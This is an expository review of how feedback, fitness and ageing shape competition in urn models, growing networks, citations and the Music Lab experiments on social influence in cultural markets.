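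The early part of a contest can also mislead when competitors differ in feedback strength as well as in fitness. *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* (2024) analyses the rare contests in which monopoly comes late. In these contests, if the eventual winner's feedback is much stronger than the loser's, the loser typically wins most of the early steps. The monopoly then begins suddenly, and the loser wins no further steps. For example, a company whose product becomes valuable only once many people use it might look like the weaker competitor until then.

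### What the urn leaves out

In the urn model, neither competitor ever quits. The guarantee that the better competitor wins under linear feedback depends heavily on this, because the better one may be behind for a very long time. Suppose each competitor started with one unit, the better one had a 10% edge, and investors closed whichever was behind after 1,000 new units. They would close the better one in about 35% of histories. Jiang and colleagues therefore suggest changing "survival of the fittest" to survival of the "fittest and persistent".

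Fitness is also fixed in the model. A real competitor can use its lead to improve, for instance by spending its revenue on research. This strengthens the feedback, and a larger $\beta$ might capture it roughly. A trailing competitor can copy the leader, which makes $r$ drift towards 1 and removes the fitness advantage that was supposed to correct an early mistake. If that advantage lasts only two years, it can't close a deficit that would take twenty. An outsider couldn't easily check whether the advantage still exists, because fitness is very hard to estimate from a short record.

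All gains in the model depend on size, but real competitors often have some income that doesn't. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, reviews a version in which two agents compete for wealth and receive fixed wages. Suppose 10% of all new wealth is wages, split evenly, and the rest follows the urn with linear feedback and $r = 1.1$. The better agent's long-run share is then 68%, compared with 100% without wages. Wages can prevent monopoly even under superlinear feedback. At $\beta = 2$ with equal ability, an even split becomes stable once wages make up more than half of new wealth. The prediction of total dominance is therefore fragile, since under linear feedback a modest amount of income that doesn't depend on size is enough to prevent it.

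Finally, the competitors in the urn have no strategy, and a leader affects its rival only by being larger. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) argues that when the leader invests more, the trailing side's own extra effort can become either less or more effective. Competition for talent could have either effect. The leader's growth weakens smaller firms if it hires people they have trained, but helps them catch up if it trains newcomers who later move to them. A single fixed $\beta$ can't represent both cases, so a feedback strength estimated in one industry may not hold in another, or even in the same industry after the rules on hiring change.

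## Whether better late entrants overtake incumbents

In the growth models without fitness, latecomers rarely overtake much older rivals. In the two-competitor urn with linear feedback, the better competitor always gets ahead eventually, but it is present from the start. Real newcomers are often better than the incumbents. Whether they overtake them depends on how much better they are, how often better competitors arrive, and whether incumbents lose their appeal with age.

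### Preferential attachment with fitness

Bianconi and Barabási, in *Competition and multiscaling in evolving networks* (2001), added fitness to the Barabási–Albert network. Each new node draws a fitness $\eta$ at random from a fixed distribution and keeps it for life. A newcomer's links then go to existing node $i$ with probability

$$\frac{\eta_i k_i}{\sum_j \eta_j k_j}$$

where $k_i$ is the number of links that node $i$ already has. This is the urn formula with linear feedback, except that new competitors keep arriving.

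The growth law follows in the same way as before. The sum in the denominator grows in proportion to the network, as $Cmt$, where $m$ is the number of links each newcomer brings and $C$ is a constant that depends on the fitness distribution. A node's expected growth rate is therefore $\eta k/(Ct)$, and a node that entered at time $s$ has

$$k(t) = m\left(\frac{t}{s}\right)^{\eta/C}$$

If every node has a fitness of 1, $C = 2$ and the growth exponent is 0.5, as in the original model. If fitness is uniform between 0 and 1, $C$ is about 1.255, so a node of fitness 0.5 has an exponent of 0.40 and a node close to the maximum has nearly 0.80. The exponent is proportional to fitness, so a node with 10% higher fitness has a 10% larger exponent.

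### How long overtaking takes

Suppose an incumbent enters at time 1 and grows as $t^a$. A better entrant arrives at time $T$ and grows as $(t/T)^b$, with $b$ larger than $a$. Setting the two sizes equal gives the time at which the entrant draws level:

$$t = T^{\,b/(b-a)} = T^{\,r/(r-1)}$$

The second form holds because the exponents are proportional to fitness, so $b/a$ equals the fitness ratio $r$. The table uses $a = 0.5$ and $T = 100$, so the incumbent has ten links when the entrant gets its first.

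| Entrant's exponent | Fitness ratio | Time of crossing | Links each has then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.1 | $10^{22}$ | $10^{11}$ |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | $10^{6}$ | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2 | $10^{4}$ | 100 |

An entrant with a 10% edge never catches up in practice, just as in the urn with a tenfold gap. An entrant that is twice as fit overtakes fairly soon. (An exponent of 1 is a limiting case, since no node can keep growing faster than the network.)

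Time here is measured by the number of nodes rather than in years. If the number of nodes grows by a constant percentage each year, an entrant that arrives $D$ years after the incumbent catches up $D/(r-1)$ years after its own arrival, whatever that percentage is, where $r$ is the entrant's fitness divided by the incumbent's. An entrant that is ten years late therefore needs a hundred years to catch up with a 10% fitness advantage, twenty with a 50% advantage, and ten if it is twice as fit.

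Luck puts a few entrants ahead sooner. When each newcomer brings one link, an entrant at $T = 100$ has about a one-in-eleven chance of getting ahead even without an edge. With a 10% edge and the exponents in the table, its chance of being ahead is about one in seven by the time the network has grown by another factor of 10,000.

### The supply of better entrants

The formula compares one entrant with one incumbent, but new entrants keep joining a growing network, and some may be better than any before them. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues proved in *First to Market is not Everything* (2007) that such a network behaves in one of three ways, depending on the fitness distribution.

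If all nodes are equally fit, the network is in the first-mover-advantage phase, where the oldest nodes are usually the largest. If fitness varies, the network is in one of two other phases. In the fit-get-richer phase, fitter nodes overtake older ones, but no node keeps a fixed share of the links. When fitness is uniformly distributed, even a node with close to the maximum fitness loses share, by a factor of about 2.5 while the network grows a hundredfold. In the innovation-pays-off phase, a constant fraction of all links keeps moving to fitter and fitter nodes.

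An accounting argument shows where the border lies. Suppose each newcomer brings one link. The growth law implies that nodes of fitness $\eta$ have received $\eta/(C-\eta)$ links each on average. Averaged over all nodes, the number received must be one, and this requirement fixes $C$. But $C$ cannot be smaller than the highest possible fitness, $h$, because the fittest nodes would then outgrow the network. The test is therefore the value of the average when $C$ is as small as it can be:

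$$I = \int \frac{\eta}{h-\eta}\, dQ(\eta)$$

where $Q$ is the fitness distribution. If $I$ is at least 1, some value of $C$ balances the account, and the fit get richer. If $I$ is below 1, a fraction $1 - I$ of the links is left over, and these go to nodes ever closer to the maximum.

For a Beta($p$, $q$) distribution, which runs from 0 to 1, the integral $I$ is $p/(q-1)$ when $q$ is above 1 and infinite otherwise. The innovation-pays-off phase therefore requires $q$ to be greater than $p + 1$. Uniform fitness is Beta(1, 1), which falls in the fit-get-richer phase. Under Beta(1, 3), $I$ is one half, so half of all new links go to nodes whose fitness approaches the maximum.

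This phase occurs only if excellent entrants are rare. Under uniform fitness, one entrant in ten has a fitness above 0.9, and these entrants compete with one another for links. Under Beta(1, 3), only one in a thousand does, so each faces mostly weak competition and grows almost as fast as the network. This rarity also delays overtaking, because a better rival to an incumbent with a fitness of 0.9 appears only once in a thousand arrivals on average. If fitness can take only a few values and the incumbent already has the highest, no better rival ever appears.

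In *Bose-Einstein condensation in complex networks* (2001), Bianconi and Barabási noticed that the equation for how nodes of differing fitness gain links also describes a gas of bosons. Nodes correspond to energy levels and links to particles, with fitter nodes at lower energies. The innovation-pays-off phase corresponds to Bose–Einstein condensation, in which a finite fraction of the particles gathers at the lowest level.

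They described this phase as "winner-takes-all", with the fittest node holding a finite share of all links. In their simulations of up to 100,000 nodes, the largest node kept a constant share. The theorem of Borgs and colleagues covers only the share held by fitness levels near the top. Borgs and colleagues left open how the fittest nodes divide that share and how fast newer ones take over, so the theorem could hold with either one lasting monopolist or a succession of ever-better leaders.

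The phases appear under a wide variety of attachment rules, as Dereich and Ortgiese (2013) prove in *Robust analysis of preferential attachment models with fitness*. In their version, every newcomer starts with the same small weight, and the integral must exceed the average number of links a newcomer brings rather than 1. Networks whose newcomers bring many links are therefore more likely to condense.

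### Age and talent on the web

The first large test used the web. In *Comment to 'Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks'*, Adamic and Huberman (2000) counted the links from other sites to each of 260,000 sites in a spring 1997 crawl, and looked up each domain's registration date. Across 120,000 sites, the correlation between age and number of links was 0.03. They concluded that sites must grow at different rates, since a popular site from 1999 would soon have more links than a bland one from 1993.

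In a reply published in *Power-Law Distribution of the World Wide Web* (2000), Barabási, Albert, Jeong and Bianconi objected that Adamic and Huberman should have averaged across sites of the same age. Barabási's group didn't have the web data, so they used 392,340 film actors, counting the people each had acted with. The counts for individual actors looked just as scattered, but the average rose with years since debut as a power of 0.49, close to the predicted 0.5. They attributed the scatter to fitness.

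The two sides therefore agreed on more than it seemed. Older competitors may well be larger on average, but a correlation of 0.03 means that a site's age barely predicts its size. The averages don't support the claim that incumbents are hard to overtake, because overtaking depends on how individual sites vary around the average. They also don't show whether that variation came from fitness or luck.

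*Experience versus Talent Shapes the Structure of the Web* (Kong, Sarshar and Roychowdhury, 2009) used 13 monthly crawls from June 2006 to June 2007, each covering 17,500 hosts and more than 22 million pages. Pages that first appeared in the same month differed enormously in their number of links a year later, following a power law with an exponent of 2.0. Preferential attachment without fitness predicts much smaller differences between pages of the same age, so luck amplified by feedback doesn't explain the differences observed.

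Kong and colleagues measured a page's fitness as the slope of its accumulated links against time, with both on logarithmic scales. They did this for about 10 million pages that survived all 13 crawls. Highly fit pages were rare, since only 6.5% of the pages more than doubled their links, and the slopes among those followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.30.

Kong and colleagues then asked how often such pages displaced established ones. They defined a "winner" as a page that started the year with fewer than 1,000 links and finished with more. If all pages had been equally fit, the winners would have been those that started closest to 1,000. They therefore chose a cutoff so that the number of pages starting between it and 1,000 links matched the actual number of winners. They found that 48% of the actual winners had started below this cutoff, close to the 48.8% their model predicted.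 The distributions they report imply a cutoff of a few hundred links, so many of these "talented winners" must have more than tripled their links in a year.

This is good evidence that a head start is far from decisive on the web. It is weaker evidence that merit overcomes a head start, because talent is measured by link growth, so a page that was in the news would count as talented. Kong and colleagues inspected several of the fittest pages by hand and found useful content, such as a table of US crime rates, but that is a small check. The web also replaces its incumbents quickly, with at least 77 pages disappearing for every 100 created.

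### First movers in citations

Citations seem to favour incumbents much more. Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, examined 2,407 physics papers on network theory, a field physicists had barely studied before 1998. The first 10% of papers to appear had received an average of 101 citations each, compared with 26 for the second 10% and 0.08 for the latest 10%.

Some of this is because earlier papers have had more time to collect citations, so Newman compared the figures with Price's model, which ignores the papers' content. He estimated the model's two constants from the overall distribution of citations, then used them without further adjustment to predict how citations vary with order of publication. The predictions fit the data well. For the second 10% of papers, for example, his constants imply an average of about 22 citations.

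Papers on "strange matter" in particle physics showed a similar advantage over 24 years. Papers on adult neural stem cells showed none, probably because they belonged to a larger existing field. An early paper gains from having no competitors, but the first paper on a new subtopic still competes with others in the larger field. *First-mover advantage explains gender disparities in physics citations* (2021) compares pairs of physics papers, one led by a man and one by a woman, and finds that the earlier paper tended to have more citations.

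Early papers may also deserve their citations, since they often contain the idea that the rest of the field develops. The paper in which Barabási and Albert proposed their model is hard to judge, because it could be a lucky first mover or a successful challenger, depending on where the field begins. Dodds and colleagues compared it with 692 later papers that have "scale-free networks" in their titles. It had 9.78 times as many citations as the trend among the others implied, and Simon's model, which has no fitness, predicts a factor of about 9.5 for the first paper. In Newman's data, however, the paper is a later entrant. It appeared a year after one by Watts and Strogatz, trailed it by 2,579 citations to 2,623 in 2008, and led by 7,955 to 7,807 in 2013.

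Newman also found late papers with far more citations than the model allows. He scored every paper by how far its citations exceeded the average for papers published around the same time, and suggested that papers with high scores would go on to be highly cited. He tested this prediction five years later in *Prediction of highly cited papers* (Newman, 2013). The fifty papers with the highest scores had gained a median of 238 citations, compared with 15.7 in random control groups.

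That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the control groups matched the fifty only in their total number of citations. A few highly cited papers could supply most of that total, leaving the typical control paper with very few. Growth relative to each paper's starting count is more informative. Citations grew by a median factor of 5.24 for the method's top fifty, compared with 2.48 for the fifty most cited papers of 2008 and 2.00 for all papers. Part of this difference arises because younger papers tend to grow faster. The fifty most cited papers still gained more in absolute terms, with a median of 376 new citations. The method's top fifty were therefore catching up only in relative terms, and most were still behind.

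### Fitness that looks like feedback

Researchers usually measure feedback by checking whether competitors with more links gain more. This can mislead, because competitors with more links may also be better. Golosovsky (2018), in *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth*, simulated 400,000 nodes without feedback. Each gained links at a rate set only by its fitness and age, and fitness varied widely. Nodes still gained links almost exactly in proportion to the number they already had, as they would under preferential attachment, because a node's past links reflected its fitness.

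A better entrant may take centuries to overtake incumbents that are growing because of their size. But if the incumbents are growing because they are good, a better entrant gains links faster than they do from the day it arrives.

Recent estimates suggest that ignoring fitness can greatly inflate measured feedback. *Spatial Dependence in Directed Preferential-Attachment Networks* (2026) reports a test on synthetic networks with a true feedback strength of 0.5. A method that ignored fitness estimated the strength at about 0.85, while one that estimated fitness and feedback together got 0.56. In the urn model, a competitor with a 10% edge could realistically close a tenfold gap at a strength of 0.5, but not under linear feedback. A modest overestimate of feedback can therefore make it look as if a better late entrant cannot catch up when it realistically could.

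*From Rapid Release to Reinforced Elite* (2025) compares preprints with journal articles. Feedback alone would need a strength of about 1.3 to produce the inequality in preprint citations, but the measured strength was below 1, so something else must contribute to the inequality. *Do Network Mechanisms in Science Vary Across Research Topics?* (November 2026) has the newest estimate for citations. It finds that a one-standard-deviation increase in its measure of preferential attachment goes with a 43% higher rate of new citations. Feedback probably accounts for much of that difference, but some of it may come from quality that earlier citations already reflected.

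### Incumbents that fade

Papers lose their appeal as they age, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that incumbents keep theirs forever. In the measurements that Golosovsky reviews, a paper's rate of new citations, for a given number already received, falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square of its age, so doubling its age cuts the rate to about a quarter. For patents, doubling the age cuts the rate to between a third and two-fifths.

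This changes the contest completely. Let $A(\tau)$ be the appeal of a paper at age $\tau$. With linear feedback, its citations $K$ grow at the rate

$$\frac{dK}{d\tau} = \eta\, A(\tau)\,(K + K_0)$$

where the small constant $K_0$ allows a paper with no citations to get its first. If appeal fades quickly enough for $A$ to have a finite total $S$ over the paper's lifetime, as it does at the measured rates, the final number of citations is

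$$K_{\text{final}} = K_0\left(e^{\eta S} - 1\right)$$

The formula for a paper's final citations does not include its publication date. Suppose $K_0 = 1$ and an incumbent has $\eta S = 4$, so it ends with 54 citations. A paper with 10% higher fitness ends with 80, however much later it appeared, as long as the field supplies citations at the same rate. Feedback now helps the better paper, turning its 10% edge in fitness into a citation lead of about 50%.

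Ageing removes the head start of ordinary incumbents, but perhaps not that of a few classic papers. Golosovsky reports that feedback in citations is slightly superlinear, with a strength of about 1.25. If so, a paper whose fitness exceeds a critical value keeps gaining citations despite its age.

Ageing also has the most consistent support when models are compared on the same data. Touwen, Bucur and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the mechanisms of network growth*, simulated 6,733 networks from nine models that combined fitness, ageing and preferential attachment in different ways. They trained a classifier to identify which model had produced a network, and it did so with 98% accuracy. They then applied it to citations in eight scientific fields from 1980 to 2015. Every classification included ageing except one, for sociology under one way of describing the data. Many included all three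 mechanisms, but others left out fitness, depending on whether the researchers divided each field's history by years or by numbers of papers.

Ageing seems to matter more than a modest fitness gap. Under linear feedback, a 10% fitness advantage is enough for a late entrant to overtake incumbents if they age, but barely helps otherwise. Products can age too. *Scale, Concentration, and Entry Timing in the Shopify App Ecosystem* (2026) finds that recent growth favoured late entrants over early ones in 88% of the categories it analyses.

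Incumbents can also improve with age. *Dynamical Fitness Models* (Cipriani and Fontanari, 2019) lets each node's fitness change over time. If nodes keep drawing new values at random, no node stays fitter than the others for long, and newcomers attach, on average, much as they would without fitness differences. If nodes keep accumulating improvements, as firms might by learning on the job, older nodes are fitter on average and their advantage grows. In that case, an entrant would have to learn faster than the incumbents, because its initial fitness advantage would not last.

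## The Music Lab experiments

Unlike a contest in a model, a real contest happens only once, so it is very hard to show that a particular success was partly luck. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, use Harry Potter as an example. Eight publishers rejected the first book before it sold millions of copies, so perhaps it could easily have flopped. A fan could answer that the book was what readers wanted and the publishers failed to see it. Sales figures can't show who is right, because they all come from the one history in which the book succeeded. To find out, someone would have to release the book in many copies of the same world and count how often it became a hit.

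Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a small market in which they could do this. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of them young Americans. Visitors saw the names of the bands and songs. They could click on a song to hear it, rate it from one to five stars, and then download it for free.

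The site randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine groups. Visitors in the independent group saw nothing about other people's choices. The other eight groups were "worlds" in which visitors saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Each world began with zero downloads and received about 700 visitors, while the independent group received about 1,400. Because the worlds had the same songs and starting point, and visitors were assigned at random, any large difference between them had to come from chance and the feedback that amplified it.

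Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice with different visitors. In experiment 1, the songs appeared in a grid, in a new random order for each visitor. In experiment 2, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, except for the independent group, which saw a column in random order. The ranked column had a much stronger effect on what people listened to. Visitors had about a 20% chance of playing the most popular song in experiment 1 and almost 50% in experiment 2, compared with 5 to 7% for a song of middling popularity.

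### Inequality and unpredictability

The first outcome measure is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If $m_i$ is song $i$'s share of all downloads in a world and $S$ is the number of songs, then

$$G = \frac{1}{2S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{j=1}^{S}|m_i - m_j|$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 if all songs have the same share and close to 1 if one song has everything. At 0.5, the shares of two songs picked at random differ, on average, by the average song's share.

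The second measure, unpredictability, is the average difference in a song's share between two worlds. Eight worlds make 28 pairs, so if $m_{i,j}$ is song $i$'s share in world $j$,

$$U = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\left(\frac{1}{28}\sum_{j<k}|m_{i,j} - m_{i,k}|\right)$$

There was only one independent group, so Salganik and colleagues split it randomly in half, compared the halves, and repeated this a thousand times.

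The Gini values below are from Salganik and Watts. The unpredictability values are from *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, a 2012 reanalysis of the data by Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues.

| | Gini, independent | Gini, eight worlds | Unpredictability, independent | Unpredictability, eight worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (random grid) | 0.24 | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
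| Experiment 2 (ranked column) | 0.19 | 0.45 to 0.56 | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |

The points are percentage points of market share, and the average song's share was 2.1%. The two independent halves differed by about as much as sampling alone would produce, since each had only around a thousand downloads. The worlds in experiment 1 differed only somewhat more than the halves did, and the talk *The puzzling nature of success in cultural markets* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2008) called the effects in that experiment modest. The worlds in experiment 2 differed three times as much as the independent halves.

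Within each experiment, the gap on both measures between the worlds and the independent group was too large to be chance. The rise in unpredictability from experiment 1 to experiment 2, about 50%, is less certain, with a $p$-value of about 0.06.

The results agree with the urn models' predictions about feedback. The hits in experiment 2 were bigger, and it was harder to predict which songs they would be. Someone who saw only one of those worlds would see clear winners and might well conclude that those songs were better.

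### How far quality determined success

Salganik and colleagues defined a song's quality as its share of downloads in the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs were the least predictable in market share, while middling songs were the least predictable in rank, probably because a few downloads could move a song many places in the middle of the ranking.

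The song Watts mentions, which ranked first in one world and 40th in another, was "Lockdown" by 52metro, as Salganik reports in *Create zero variable cost data*, a section of his book *Bit by Bit*. People probably quote this example because it is extreme, and few other songs are likely to have varied as much.

"This Upcoming Winter" by Ember Sky is a less cherry-picked example, chosen because it comes first in the data files that Salganik (2008) documents in *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets*. In the eight worlds of experiment 1, it had 15, 10, 18, 40, 14, 25, 37 and 28 downloads. The independent group had twice as many visitors as each world and downloaded it 44 times, so we would expect about 22 downloads in a world without feedback. The standard deviation across the eight worlds is 11 downloads, compared with about 5 from sampling alone. So even in the experiment with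 the weaker feedback, the song had four times as many downloads in one world as in another.

Luck largely cancels out when results are averaged over several worlds. Salganik and Watts averaged each song's rank over the eight worlds of experiment 1 and did the same for the eight worlds of experiment 2. The two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.93, so some songs did tend to do better than others with this audience. But a real market produces only one result, so luck isn't averaged out.

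Salganik and Watts also tested how well quality predicts the songs' shares in a single world. Guessing that all 48 songs have equal shares in a world of experiment 2 gives a total error, summed over all songs, of 0.77 out of a maximum of 2. Guessing that each song has the same share as in the independent group lowers the total to 0.65, an improvement of only 16%.

The other 84% can't all be attributed to luck. Independent shares are much more equal than shares in the worlds, so they would underestimate the hits' shares even if feedback had left the songs in the same order. Some of the error is sampling noise. The exercise shows that knowing people's separate preferences isn't enough to predict market shares, but it can't isolate the part that nobody could have predicted.

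### A different audience

Teenagers may be unusually open to influence, so Salganik and Watts repeated experiment 2 with 2,930 people, recruited mostly by emailing participants in an earlier online study. Of the new participants, 63% were 25 or older, compared with 10% in experiment 2, and more of them lived outside the United States. They also liked the songs less, downloading 17% of those they played, compared with 40% in the earlier experiment.

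Inequality in the new worlds was about as high as in experiment 2. Unpredictability was again higher than in the independent group, but apparently lower than in experiment 2. The experiment was a weak test of unpredictability because it had only two influence worlds, and so only one pair to compare.

Salganik and Watts suspect that unpredictability fell because the new visitors explored more. In the influence worlds, these visitors played an average of 7.2 songs each, compared with 3.5 in experiment 2, so a good song was less likely to go unnoticed. If that is right, the role of luck depends partly on how much people try before they choose. The two audiences differed in too many other ways for the experiment to confirm this explanation.

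Different songs succeeded with the new audience. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad by the singer Dante, was in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of experiment 2 but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. Using songs' shares in one of the new worlds to predict their shares in a world of experiment 2 was only 2% better than guessing that all songs had equal shares. Predicting in the other direction was 3% worse than that guess. The result in a single market depends on both local taste and local luck, and neither necessarily carries over to another market.

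### What people try and what they keep

Music Lab participants first decided whether to play a song and then whether to download it. Krumme and colleagues argue that other people's choices affected only the first decision. Their evidence is that in the independent group of experiment 2, the songs people clicked on most were no more likely than others to be downloaded once played. This suggests that songs with catchy titles were no more likeable than the rest. But it can't show that download counts had no effect on the decision to download, because nobody in that group saw them.

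The overall download rates are more direct evidence. In experiment 1, visitors who could see the counts downloaded 30.2% of the songs they played, compared with 29.3% in the independent group. In experiment 2, the figures were 40.1% and 38.8%. The gap was larger in the repetition with older visitors, where the figures were 19.3% and 14.3%. Either the counts led those visitors to better songs, or popularity made them keener on what they heard.

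"This Upcoming Winter" also fits the two-step account fairly well. Its plays ranged from 48 to 124 across the worlds, far more variation than sampling alone would produce. The share of plays that led to a download ranged from 21% to 40%, which could plausibly be chance with so few listeners.

Krumme and colleagues turned the two steps into an urn model. The chance that the next play goes to song $i$ is

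$$\frac{V_i\,(cA_i + D_i)}{\sum_j V_j\,(cA_j + D_j)}$$

where $V_i$ is the visibility of the song's position on the screen, $A_i$ is its share of plays in the independent group, and $D_i$ is its downloads so far. Once played, the song gains a download with a fixed probability $q_i$. Feedback is therefore linear, and a song's fitness is $q_i$ multiplied by its visibility.

The constant $c$ can be read as a number of imaginary downloads that each world began with, divided among the songs according to the attraction of their titles. The best fit was $c = 900$ for experiment 1 and $c = 200$ for experiment 2. In experiment 1, a world ended with about 830 real downloads, still fewer than the imaginary ones, so early luck mattered less. In experiment 2, the real downloads outnumbered the imaginary ones after only a fifth of the run. With this one adjustable number per experiment, the model came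 close to both the observed inequality and unpredictability.

People tend to click on whatever is at the top, and they did so even in the independent group, where the order was random. Experiment 2 therefore changed two things at once, making popularity easier to see and giving popular songs the best positions. According to MIT News, the reanalysis found that the layout of the sites may explain as much of the unpredictability as social influence does.

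### Ranking by estimated quality

The same model suggests why sorting by popularity is risky. Once a song has many downloads, its percentage growth depends on $V_i q_i$. If all positions were equally visible, the song with the highest $q_i$ would eventually win, as under linear feedback generally. Sorting by popularity gives the most visible position to whichever song is ahead, so a worse song can stay on top indefinitely if its advantage in visibility is larger than its rival's advantage in quality.

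Sorting songs by quality instead gives the best song the most visible position. *Aligning Popularity and Quality in Online Cultural Markets* proves that, in a model of this kind, the best product then gains a monopoly with probability 1. Inequality becomes extreme, but the dominant product is the best one.

*Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2017) tested this with ten science news stories and 1,621 people who had clicked on an online advertisement. Each person chose a story from a list, read it, and could then recommend it. Participants were divided into 16 worlds of about 100 people each, with four worlds for each of four kinds of list. The first ranked stories by popularity and showed a bar for each story's recommendations. The second showed the same bars but ranked stories by estimated quality, the fraction of readers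 who recommended them. The third ranked stories by estimated quality and the fourth listed them in random order, both without bars.

| List | Average share of the top story | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity, with bars | 50% | 0.57 |
| Quality, with bars | 35% | 0.52 |
| Quality, no bars | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random, no bars | 19% | 0.35 |

When the list was sorted by popularity, each of the four worlds had a different winner, and two of the winners were stories that relatively few of their readers recommended. In both of those worlds, the winner was the first story anyone recommended. When the list was sorted by quality and the bars were still visible, two stories of similar quality won all four worlds, and unpredictability was significantly lower than under the popularity ranking.

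Position was a large part of the reason. When stories appeared in random order, the top story received about 30% of clicks, roughly four times as many as the average story below it. The fraction of readers who recommended a story ranged only from about 35% to 50%. A fourfold advantage in clicks easily outweighs a quality difference of that size.

Abeliuk and colleagues conclude that unpredictability comes from the way a market uses social influence and is not inherent in social influence. The comparison with popularity ranking supports this conclusion, but the experiment favoured quality ranking in one respect. The quality estimates pooled data from all 16 worlds, so at any moment every quality-ranked world showed the stories in the same order. That would have made those worlds resemble one another even if the estimates had been wrong. A real website has data only from its own users, and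 its estimates might be poor early on, when choices matter most.

The experiment was also too small to show that quality ranking removes all the added unpredictability. The difference between quality ranking with bars and random order had a $p$-value of 0.066, and Abeliuk and colleagues calculated that they would need 16 worlds of each kind to detect a difference of that size.

### Limits of the design

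Random assignment makes Music Lab strong evidence that visible popularity can cause both inequality and unpredictability. It is weaker evidence about how often popularity elevates bad products, because it measured "quality" as popularity among people choosing alone. Those people chose what to play from names only, and at least half played just one song. A song with a dull title could therefore score badly even if nearly everyone who heard it liked it. Salganik and Watts later used "appeal" instead of "quality", partly to avoid claiming too much.

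In some cases, listeners in the worlds may even have judged the songs better than the independent group did. Krumme and colleagues simulated a much longer version of experiment 2, with 100,000 plays instead of 2,500. Downloads per 100 plays rose from about 39 to 51, because the counts increasingly led visitors to songs that people liked once they heard them. Yet the most popular songs still differed between worlds, and inequality rose to a Gini coefficient of 0.69.

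The songs were also free, and they sounded the same however many people had downloaded them. A messaging app or an operating system, by contrast, becomes more useful as more people adopt it, so it can be sensible to choose the popular one even over a rival one would prefer if both had the same number of users. This feedback may be much stronger than the social influence in Music Lab, and choices made independently would be a poor guide to which product is best for users. Salganik and colleagues expected influence to be stronger in real cultural markets too, because of marketing, media attention and the fact that there are far more products than anyone can sample.

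Finally, the runs were short, and a song had only about 20 downloads by the end of an average world. In the 2006 paper's supplement, Salganik and colleagues note that inequality and unpredictability were fairly stable as visitors arrived, and conclude that more visitors probably wouldn't have changed the results much. But those measures are averages over all the songs, and they could stay level while the better songs slowly overtook the lucky ones. A 10% edge in an urn with linear feedback can take far longer than 700 visitors to show. In a fourth experiment, Salganik and Watts inverted the rankings to study whether the lucky songs would have kept their places, and a later reanalysis examined the same question by checking whether the worlds converge.

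## Whether early mistakes of popularity correct themselves

Whether Music Lab's lucky songs would eventually have lost their places depends on how strongly people respond to popularity. An **influence curve** describes this response. Suppose people choose one after another between options A and B, and B is better in the Music Lab sense, meaning that more people pick it when they can't see others' choices. The influence curve gives the chance that the next person picks A, for every share of past choices A might hold.

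If A holds 80% of past choices but has only a 60% chance of winning the next one, its share tends to fall. Its share tends to rise only where the curve lies above the diagonal, the line on which A's chance of winning the next choice equals its present share. In *The marginal majority effect*, Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024) prove under mild assumptions that A has a positive probability of keeping a majority for good (lock-in) if and only if the curve rises above the diagonal somewhere to the right of 50%.

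In the Pólya urn with equal competitors, the influence curve is the diagonal, so the shares can settle anywhere. Under linear feedback, when one competitor has a 10% edge, the worse competitor's curve is below the diagonal, but never by more than 2.4 percentage points, so any lead it has is certain to disappear, but very slowly. At $\beta = 2$, the worse competitor's curve rises above the diagonal at the tipping point and stays above it, so that competitor can win permanently.

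*Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) gives an example of how an early mistake can correct itself. Only 15% of people naturally prefer option A, but by chance 95% of the first group pick it. The next group gives equal weight to its own taste and A's popularity, so 55% of them pick A, halfway between 15% and 95%. If the groups are the same size, A's overall share is then 75%. By the same rule, 45% of the third group pick A, and its overall share falls to 65%. A loses its overall majority with the seventh group, and its share eventually falls to 15%.

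The decline slows because each new group is a smaller part of the total. Under this rule, A's excess over 15% halves each time the number of choosers quadruples. If people gave popularity a weight of 90%, A would still lose in the end, but halving the excess would take about a thousand times as many choosers.

### Turning the song rankings upside down

In their fourth experiment, published in 2008, Salganik and Watts let two Music Lab worlds run normally for a while and then inverted the rankings that visitors saw. The most downloaded song swapped positions and displayed download counts with the least downloaded, the second with the 47th, and so on through all 24 pairs. The false counts attracted downloads to the worse songs at first.

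van de Rijt later examined the 20 pairs in which the inversion had put the worse song ahead. In every one, the worse song's share of the pair's downloads after the inversion was smaller than the share visitors had first seen. Even the song that had dropped from first place to last recovered. Among the second half of visitors after the inversion, it narrowly beat the song that had taken its place in one world, by 75 downloads to 74, and clearly beat it in the other, by 99 to 58.

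He also analyzed the 16 original worlds, where nobody had tampered with the counts. He split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and measured how well the songs' ranking in each half matched their ranking by quality. The correlation rose in 15 of the 16 worlds. In experiment 1 it rose on average from 0.63 to 0.78, almost the 0.79 he would expect from equally small samples of people choosing alone. In experiment 2, where the site sorted songs by popularity, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, while the corresponding benchmark was 0.75.

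So popularity moved towards quality, but less completely where feedback was stronger. A correlation across 48 songs is also a poor guide to which song comes first. In the one world where the correlation fell, song 31 was more popular than song 25 in both halves, although song 25 was the most popular in all the other worlds of that experiment. In the long simulation by Krumme and colleagues, worlds kept different hits even after 100,000 plays, which is another reason to doubt that every world would have ended up with the same winner.

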